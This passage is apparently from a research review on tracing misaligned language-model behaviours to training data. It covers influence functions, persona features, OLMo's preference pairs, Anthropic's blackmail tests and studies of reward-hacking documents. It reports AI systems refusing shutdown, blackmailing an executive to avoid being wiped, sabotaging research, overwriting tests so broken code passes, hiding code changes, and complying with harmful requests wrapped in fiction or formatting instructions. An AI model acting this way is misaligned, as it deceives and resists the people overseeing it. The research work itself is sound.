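Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples often made the model more malicious than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the maliciousness score was about 1 after training on everything and about 10 after training on a selected subset. The good half of the data had evidently been suppressing the trait.

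The two methods without gradients did well on opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics errors, however, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. A wrong sum in a calm worked solution probably produces activations far from the malice direction, even if training on many such sums makes a model worse in other ways. For sycophancy, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the model's own reply helped.

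The times exclude computing the inverse curvature, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to generate a reply to every prompt. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote for training assistants. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of only 0.8.

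This is an impressive saving, but some of the drop in harm may come from training on less data. Harm rose with the amount of data in these experiments, so a random 5% of the data would probably also have produced a less harmful model than the full set. The evil scores were also all close to the bottom of the scale.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2's preference data

In the four half-bad datasets, the researchers knew which examples were bad. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had learned by accident. Their paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Ai2 released the model's checkpoints from before and after DPO.

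Both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of attempts. Other harmless instructions about length, tone or format had a similar effect, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

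To build a vector for this habit, the researchers had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 replies per request from both checkpoints, with and without the instructions, and kept the 150 requests for which only the later checkpoint gave harmful replies, and only when the instructions were present. Then they computed two kinds of vector, using the earlier checkpoint's activations throughout:

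behaviour vector = average over the 150 requests of [a(later checkpoint's reply) − a(earlier checkpoint's reply)]

vector of a training pair = a(accepted reply) − a(rejected reply)

The score of a training pair is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Steering the earlier checkpoint with the behaviour vector made it comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its replies to the same requests without one. The vector therefore seems to represent this specific behaviour rather than compliance in general.

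In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected reply refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and several were for crude or sexual stories, with detailed instructions about style. None of the top five pairs involved a request for false claims about a competitor, so a search for such requests would probably have missed these pairs.

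Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage. They measured harmful replies on 120 requests from real conversations with chatbots:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four models | 84% |

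They also removed random pairs for comparison, which made this a proper retraining test. The first result is the clearest evidence that the pairs contributed to the habit. Swapping the replies gives weaker evidence because, like IF-Guide's penalty, it could also suppress a habit the model had learned elsewhere. Swapping slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, and both changes made it refuse a few more harmless requests.

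For the third, less selective change, Xiao and Aranguri dropped four of the 20 language models that Ai2 had used to write the replies, choosing those whose accepted replies appeared most often among the high-scoring pairs. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the other two changes.

Ai2's method of making the pairs may explain why so many rewarded compliance. GPT-4o graded several replies to each prompt, and Ai2 used the best as the accepted reply and a random one of the rest as the rejected reply. A refusal follows none of the user's instructions about tone or length, so a grader that rewards following instructions may give it a lower score.

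When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the vector worked better than either a language model that compared the toxicity of the two replies or a gradient-based method, though both of those did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring all the pairs with the vector cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector, which required the two checkpoints to write 3.2 million replies and a language model to grade every one. At the price of the toxicity comparison, the grading alone would cost around $2,000. The method saves money only if developers already have examples of the behaviour or can find them by generating fewer replies.

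### Finding habits without a query

Xiao and Aranguri noticed the formatting habit while reading chatbot conversations. They also tried to find habits without deciding in advance what to look for. For each chatbot prompt in a random sample, they computed a vector representing the difference between the two checkpoints' replies. They compared these vectors with those of random training pairs to build a large table of similarities. A clustering algorithm then reordered the rows and columns to place similar ones next to each other.

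Some of the resulting blocks reflected harmless changes, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The accepted training replies complied with the requests in one of these blocks but refused them in the other, where the model became more compliant even though training on those pairs should have made it less so.

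The researchers did not set the algorithm to look for harmful compliance, but they already knew about one form of it. The clusters also mixed requests that had formatting instructions with requests that did not. The researchers don't claim that they would have found the formatting habit through clustering alone.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) took the idea further by predicting a model's new behaviours before the DPO run. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* is a shorter account of this work. They used Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, and ran most of the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

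The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal or a web link. The prediction has three steps:

1. Find the features that are active in both replies of every pair, and group features that tend to occur together into concepts.
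2. Group the pairs by the concepts in their replies, ignoring which reply was accepted.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often each concept appears in the accepted replies than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the data.

Suppose refusals appear in 20% of accepted replies and 60% of rejected replies to requests for drugs in a fictional setting, and equally often in accepted and rejected replies to other requests. The method would predict that DPO makes the model refuse such drug requests less often. The subtraction matters because accepted replies are often longer, so many features appear in them more often for that reason alone.

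Bhalla and colleagues compared these predictions with the features in the model's replies before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes after particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for prompts that users write.

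The analysis correctly pointed to a weakening of the model's safeguards. Many of the pairs responsible wrapped a harmful request in fiction, such as a world where "all real-world ethics are thrown out the window". It also revealed habits that few people would think to test for:

- After requests for help with sensitive subjects, the model added more links, nearly all of them invented.
- It praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed.
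- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

The fish stories are the best example of a behaviour nobody had looked for. In the pairs behind them, the accepted reply contained the scene and the rejected reply was a refusal. Ai2 (2026) says such tracing is possible because it released the individual replies and intermediate checkpoints.

To check the method against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the training data so that the replies mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its replies on unrelated tests. The researchers identified this habit with their method and largely prevented it by changing the training.

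Narrower behaviours were harder to correct. Of the invented links, the physics flattery, the strange fan fiction and the ability to recognise test questions, only the invented links became less frequent by a statistically significant amount. The model kept some of its tendency to write the fan fiction even after the researchers removed the matching pairs, and they found a much larger group of such stories in the fine-tuning data from before DPO. Correctly predicting what one training stage will amplify therefore does not show where the behaviour began.

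### What activates a misalignment feature

The methods so far score post-training examples, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the kind of web text that a model's behaviour comes from. They work at OpenAI and had access to GPT-4o's activations and some of its pretraining data, which they used to train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

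"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" studies versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, which caused emergent misalignment. The researchers measured which features fine-tuning made more active on 44 test prompts, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment. Steering with the strongest feature raised the share of misaligned replies from 0% to 57%. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed the behaviour.

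Finally, the researchers read the passages that activated each feature most. For the strongest feature, these were mostly quotations of toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". It also responded to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by having it play a character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. One responded most to long passages of satirical bad advice, another to sarcastic remarks in reported speech, and a third to sarcastic quotations from fictional characters. The rest included features for scathing reviews and for fan fiction about conflict.

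Much of this text is fiction or satire, and its writers were not endorsing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model misbehaves on other subjects too.

The steering experiments show that the features affect the model's behaviour, but not that the model learned them from these passages. The passages are examples of text that activates the features in the trained model. They came from WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, and a collection of chats, not from the autoencoder's training data.

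Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search with four open-weight models and one million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining data. The pages that activated the misalignment features most strongly were largely blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. Many were about villains, domination or coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse.

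They then fine-tuned three of the models on such pages. With lightly edited pages, the models gave misaligned replies at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case about a third of replies were incoherent. When the training data was instead new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4%, with far less incoherence. In the model that reached 10.4%, questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0%, so the subject of the pages mattered, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style. The experiment did not repeat pretraining, so it does not show whether the features would have formed without such pages.

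### Tone, and the stage of training

A concept vector captures every difference between the two groups of replies used to compute it. If the malicious replies are also ruder or more theatrical than the harmless ones, the vector will partly measure tone. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models responded most to instructional, explanatory web pages, which reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's default tone. Similarly, when Bhalla and colleagues tried to isolate bold text, some of their classifiers reacted to any decorative formatting, and filtering with them also reduced emojis and tables.

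A malice vector used for tracing might therefore flag a savage restaurant review and miss a calm, technical page that recommends a dangerous dose. One remedy is to build the vector from harmful and harmless replies matched for tone, for instance by including polite harmful replies and rude harmless ones. Retraining without the flagged text is still necessary to check the result. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that for most of the broad habits they studied, no attribution method beat removing text at random.

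Most of these experiments also concern post-training data, where every example has a prompt and a reply, and preference data pairs a better reply with a worse one. A web page has no prompt, reply or contrasting answer, so projection difference would need an artificial split, such as letting the model continue the first half of the page. The vector filter could score a page directly with at most one forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text. That is a lot of computation for a whole pretraining corpus but feasible for a sample.

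A harder problem is that the method, like influence functions, starts from a finished model. A story's projection on the malice direction does not measure whether the story helped form that direction early in pretraining.

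## Stories, discussion and research papers about misbehaving AI

Web text contains many stories about AI that turns on its makers, along with essays warning about it and research papers on testing for it. A prompt describing the model as an AI that is about to be switched off resembles the opening of such a story, and the model may continue it the way these stories usually go. This idea is known as "self-fulfilling misalignment", after a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Resemblance alone can't show that the stories caused the behaviour, though the strong resemblance makes the idea easy to believe.

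### The assistant that refused to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to trace three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant acted like a rogue AI. In one, the user explains that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. It refuses and says it enjoys living and learning.

For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Hal, a spaceship's computer, tells the crew that it enjoys working with human beings and asks why they can't stay. In the next passage, which has no AI in it, a man dying of thirst in the desert encounters a snake and struggles to stay alive. A separate keyword search found a monologue about chronic illness, in which the writer's body, brain and bowels argue through a bad day. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme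 of wanting to go on living or operating when the end may be near.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared little with the reply except short phrases. One was about Anglican churches in America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to "continue existing".

The other two replies showed the same change with size. These are some of the influential passages, with their scores:

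| Reply | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to make paperclips that includes defending the factory against shutdown | The word "paper", repeated for a whole page (0.910) | An article on whether a self-aware machine would hide its abilities until it could protect itself (0.075) |
| A statement that the assistant's goal is to gain power and resources | A page about Minecraft servers (0.229) | An article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch (0.088) |

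For the larger model, almost all the most influential passages for these two replies were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Fiction was prominent only for the shutdown reply. As with the other queries, the influence was spread over many passages.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating examples and descriptions of such behaviour. The imitation seems to be more abstract than copying, because they found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, even though their keyword search favoured passages with matching words. They regard their findings as only weak evidence against the alternative, that the model was planning how to reach a goal. If it had been planning, passages about complex plans should have appeared in the results. None did, but the influence of such passages could be spread over too many documents for any to stand out.

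The researchers did not conclude that the assistant would have agreed to a shutdown if the novel had been missing from the corpus. The scores don't cover the assistant's fine-tuning, and nobody retrained a model without the passages.

### Where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model works as an agent with access to a company's email. In one, the model learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in such tests. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account for the public from May 2026.

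Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a statement covered in reports such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The company added that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

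The evidence is in a longer technical post. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was rewarding such behaviour by accident;
- the behaviour was a side effect of other post-training, such as training for capabilities;
- safety training had left a gap, and in situations outside its coverage the model behaved as pretraining had taught it to.

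They think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats without tools, so it had little to do with an agent reading a company's email.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it, and that safety training has changed its expectations for the character called Claude more than for AI characters in general. The test shows that some of the good behaviour depends on the name, but it gives much less evidence about where the bad behaviour comes from, because a new name would bring out behaviour learned from any other source, whether science fiction or office thrillers.

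Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety training had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this is fair evidence that the training did not accidentally reward misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that misbehaviour is not a side effect of capability training, because the run concentrated on alignment data. The reinforcement learning in the technical post likewise used exercises aimed at harmlessness.

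These results make a source in pretraining plausible, but they don't show that the source is text about evil AI. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they describe no experiment that removed science fiction from pretraining or scored pretraining documents for their influence on the blackmail.

### The training that reduced it

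Kutasov and colleagues have much stronger evidence that their remedies work. The first four rows of the table are averages across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and the last row is for blackmail alone.

| Added training | Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of an AI that passes up similar temptations | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of transcripts, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 22% | 3% |
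| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 22% | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AI | Not stated | 65% | 19% |

Stories also helped in a smaller experiment. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters who act in line with the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained only on the chats, though none of the stories was written to be about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories about characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and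 say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

Training on good stories corrected the behaviour, but that doesn't show that bad stories caused it, because the training could override a habit regardless of which documents had taught it. The same applies to the most efficient remedy, training on ethical advice in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion. Its success doesn't mean the blackmail came from a shortage of good advice.

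According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, so their improvement is partly limited to similar situations. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. In a follow-up study, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These actions less obviously resemble science fiction, so they are harder to explain as a model continuing a familiar plot.

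### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

A direct test of the idea is to pretrain the same model on different amounts of such text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, in four versions:

- Unfiltered: the data as it was.
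- Filtered: a list of words and phrases removed most text about AI, along with text that described robots and other intelligent non-human beings in negative terms. This was 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data. Other documents from the same corpus filled the gap.
- More misaligned AI: the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
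- More aligned AI: the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves well.

The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, so the main experiment doesn't separate fiction from other writing.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the rest on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from the articles and podcasts. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

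| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| More misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| More aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is the best evidence so far that existing text about AI makes a model's choices worse, because the researchers removed real documents and trained again. But the filter was crude. It removed favourable and neutral text as well as hostile text, and one page it removed was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model with a random 9% of the text replaced, and they trained each version only once.

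The filtered model may have learned too little about AI to answer in the role of one. Its answers were closer to chance on personality tests where the prompt said it was an AI. But guessing on two-option questions would give a rate of 50%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the 22% rate. The model may have relied on what it had learned about good behaviour in general.

On the article questions, adding documents about well-behaved AI changed the rate six times as much as adding documents about misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on the textbook questions. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains so many examples of misaligned AI that adding more makes little difference.

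The timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues trained the unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them about misaligned AI, the rate rose to 74%. The main experiment used ten times as much synthetic text but spread it over the whole run, and the rate reached only 51%.

Post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs reduced the differences but did not remove them. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to correct in post-training. When the bad examples came at the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 43%, worse than for the unfiltered model. The effect that remains after post-training therefore depends on when the model read the documents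 as well as on their content.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through 728 million more tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But the examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, since all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

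Fiction on its own worked much less well in this study than the main set of documents. The researchers tested one mix of classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with friendly AI companions added, and another of 28,872 stories about a virtuous character represented by a new token. Many of the tokens in long stories describe scenery and plot, and these were mostly far from the high-stakes choices in the test. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it used larger models and had the stories written around its constitution, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

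The test only measures which of two letters a model gives a higher probability, so a model that picks the right letter might still behave badly as an agent. But the questions do seem to detect something real, since models with emergent misalignment chose the misaligned action much more often.

### Documents about reward hacking

Research and documentation might affect a model even if they contain no story for it to continue. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in early 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that broken code passes.

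The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One set (149.9 million tokens) described Claude as a model that always hacks its rewards when it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) said that Claude never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks where a model could cheat, such as writing a phone review, where it could exaggerate.

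In the largest model of an internal Anthropic series (Anthropic doesn't give the sizes), reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that described Claude as a cheat, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The results were less consistent in smaller models. One did not cheat more after the first set, and another did not cheat less after the second.

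Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. When the researchers trained the Haiku model only to format its answers, the version trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. After realistic post-training, this rate was zero or nearly zero. Deceptive behaviour also returned to normal, except for a small increase in deceptive reasoning under one training scheme. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of these may be noise. Under some schemes, the model was also still more likely to flatter users' political views.

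Another experiment suggests that the documents can have an effect that stays hidden until later training. After supervised training, none of the models reasoned much about how to maximise reward. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often.

Hu, Wright and colleagues call their work preliminary and point out that their method exaggerates the effect. They trained each model three times on a large, concentrated set of documents at the end of pretraining, whereas real papers about reward hacking are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Their documents also made claims about Claude by name.

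The study still broadens the hypothesis. The models seem to have learned a claim about how Claude behaves and acted on it in unrelated tasks, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. One such task was a request for a phone review, which does not resemble the start of a story about a rogue AI. A search limited to stories that resemble the harmful scene would miss documents that make claims about Claude's behavior.

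Real research papers may have similar effects. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes an Anthropic paper that found signs that earlier alignment papers influenced a model's behaviour in some tests. This is a problem for testing as well as training, because a model trained on text about a test may recognise it. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues used models from before the blackmail tests were published.

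### Whether to remove the text

Some people have concluded that researchers should publish less about how AI might go wrong. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about the reward-hacking study, argues that public descriptions of these outcomes could make them more likely. The experiments give only limited support for this, because they used hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and no one has shown that a single ordinary forum post or paper has a measurable effect. Keeping such work private would also make it harder for others to find and fix the problems.

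A developer could instead publish freely and filter the training data, but Tice and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this, even though filtering lowered the rates they measured. When they had already added documents about well-behaved AI, also filtering the data reduced the rate on the article questions only from 9% to 4%, and the difference largely disappeared after post-training. They judge the gain too small to justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. They would still consider removing especially harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

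Their main concern is that filtering would leave a model ignorant. Many documents about good behaviour show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, and a model trained on filtered text sees almost no such decisions. If it later discovers reward hacking by trial and error, it will have read nothing that explains why its developers object. It would also be of little use to a researcher or official who needs help with the risks of AI.

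However, teaching a model that an action is wrong can also make its behaviour worse. The Anthropic paper quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes that models learn from pretraining that reward hacking and misalignment go together. A model that is then rewarded for hacking starts to misbehave in other ways. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable reduced this spread, presumably because hacking no longer implied a bad character. If this is right, the condemnation of hacking in the pretraining text is partly why the misbehaviour spreads.

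A filter for text about AI would also miss stories about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on very short synthetic stories in which helpful human characters become harmful after an insult. The assistant then also became harmful after an insult in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories. The passage about the man in the desert, one of the top passages for the shutdown reply, may be a naturally occurring example of this effect. Developers can't filter out every story with a character who wants to stay alive, because that would remove most of literature.

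### A script without a motive

A more basic objection is that a story may show a model how to misbehave without giving it a reason to. The article about the coffee-fetching robot argues that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. If this is correct, a capable agent could reach the same conclusion without having read the article, and deleting the article would only change how the agent expresses that conclusion.

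The blackmail tests can't settle this, because they combine a familiar plot with a goal and a threat to that goal. In a typical example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model reasons that its task is to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. This could be real reasoning from a goal or an imitation of how AI characters reason in fiction, and the text would look much the same either way.

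The two explanations predict different results from training a model without stories and essays about rogue AI. If the model is following a script, it should blackmail less, even when the goal and the threat stay the same. If it is reasoning from its goal, removing the text should matter less, and its behaviour should depend more on how strongly the prompt states the goal. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues would be a natural one to test, but at 6.9 billion parameters it isn't capable enough to work as an agent.

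## Whether removing the traced documents removes the behaviour

A retraining test checks whether a behaviour weakens when a model is retrained without the traced documents. In 2026, two teams ran such tests on versions of Olmo 3, and their results seem to conflict. One team changed the rate of emergent misalignment by choosing which examples of bad advice to delete. The other traced an assistant's ordinary habits and deleted up to a quarter of the data, but for most habits, deleting the traced examples worked no better than deleting examples at random.

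### Why the comparison must be with random removal

The test has five steps:

1. Measure the behaviour in a model trained on all the data.
2. Score the documents and delete the highest-scoring share, say 10%.
3. Train again from the same starting point with the same settings.
4. Delete a random 10% instead, and train again.
5. Repeat both kinds of run with different random seeds, and compare the averages.

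The effect of choosing these documents rather than others is

average f after random removal − average f after traced removal

where f is the measured rate of the behaviour. Suppose a model makes threats in 4.0% of its replies, and in 3.0% after a developer deletes the highest-scoring tenth of the fine-tuning data. Those documents seem to account for a quarter of the threats. But if deleting a random tenth lowers the rate to 3.1%, the choice of documents made a difference of only 0.1 points.

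Removing random documents can affect a model because it shortens training. *LoRIF* (2026) tests attribution scores by deleting up to a quarter of the training text of a small GPT-2, and notes that a model making the same number of passes over less data takes fewer training steps. A developer can repeat some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps. Comparing against random removal also accounts for side effects that nobody thought to correct for.

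Results also vary by chance, because retraining on an identical dataset generally gives a different model (*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, enough to hide a real effect of 5 points. Averaging twelve runs of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 3 × √(2/12) ≈ 1.2 points. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the same five seeds for every scoring method and deletes a different random set of examples for each seed.

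The scores also vary between runs, as they did in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, and *f-INE* (2025) warns that examples that look unimportant in one run may matter in the next. Deleting the lowest-scoring documents is a useful extra check, and should make the behaviour more common.

### Deleting a fifth of the bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Most were unrelated to careers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were rare before the fine-tuning and made up about 45% of answers after it.

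The researchers scored the training examples with EK-FAC, deleted a fifth of them and fine-tuned again. They trained 12 models for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orders of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
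| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Since all the examples were bad advice, WildGuard could rank them only by how harmful they were. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with half good and half bad advice. Given one example of each kind, WildGuard scored the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so 92% of the time. Yet deleting examples by their EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment slightly more. Evidently, a method that is better at recognising bad advice is not necessarily better at finding the bad advice that changes the model most.

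Deleting a fifth of the data caused only a small drop, from 45% to 40%, probably because the model needs very little bad advice to become misaligned. Training on only 5% of the examples, about 295, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of them. Deleting a fifth still leaves 4,720 examples, sixteen times as many as that 5%.

Small subsets are therefore a better test of the ranking. The rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the data Paulo and colleagues chose. They also sorted the data by influence, split it into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower. The rate fell across the tenths in between, though not at every step, so the scores are informative across the whole dataset, not only at its extremes.

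Training on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. This may be because training lasted fewer than four steps, all while the learning rate was still rising from zero. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% produced almost none. But in the main experiment, repeating examples after a deletion barely changed the results, so the number of steps doesn't explain the differences in the table.

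The influential examples were often absurd. In one, the assistant tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. In a typical example from the bottom of the ranking, the assistant recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence was moderately correlated with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

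The rankings carried over only partly to other models. Rankings from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Deleting Olmo's training examples according to scores from a Qwen or Llama model usually changed misalignment in the expected direction, but by less than using Olmo's own scores. In the IF-Guide experiments on toxicity, scores from a small proxy model worked almost as well as the trained model's own, perhaps because all those models were trained on the same text.

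### Deleting the examples behind ordinary habits

Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that become more common when Olmo 3 is fine-tuned into an assistant:

- using bold type and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- giving politically liberal answers;
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
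- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

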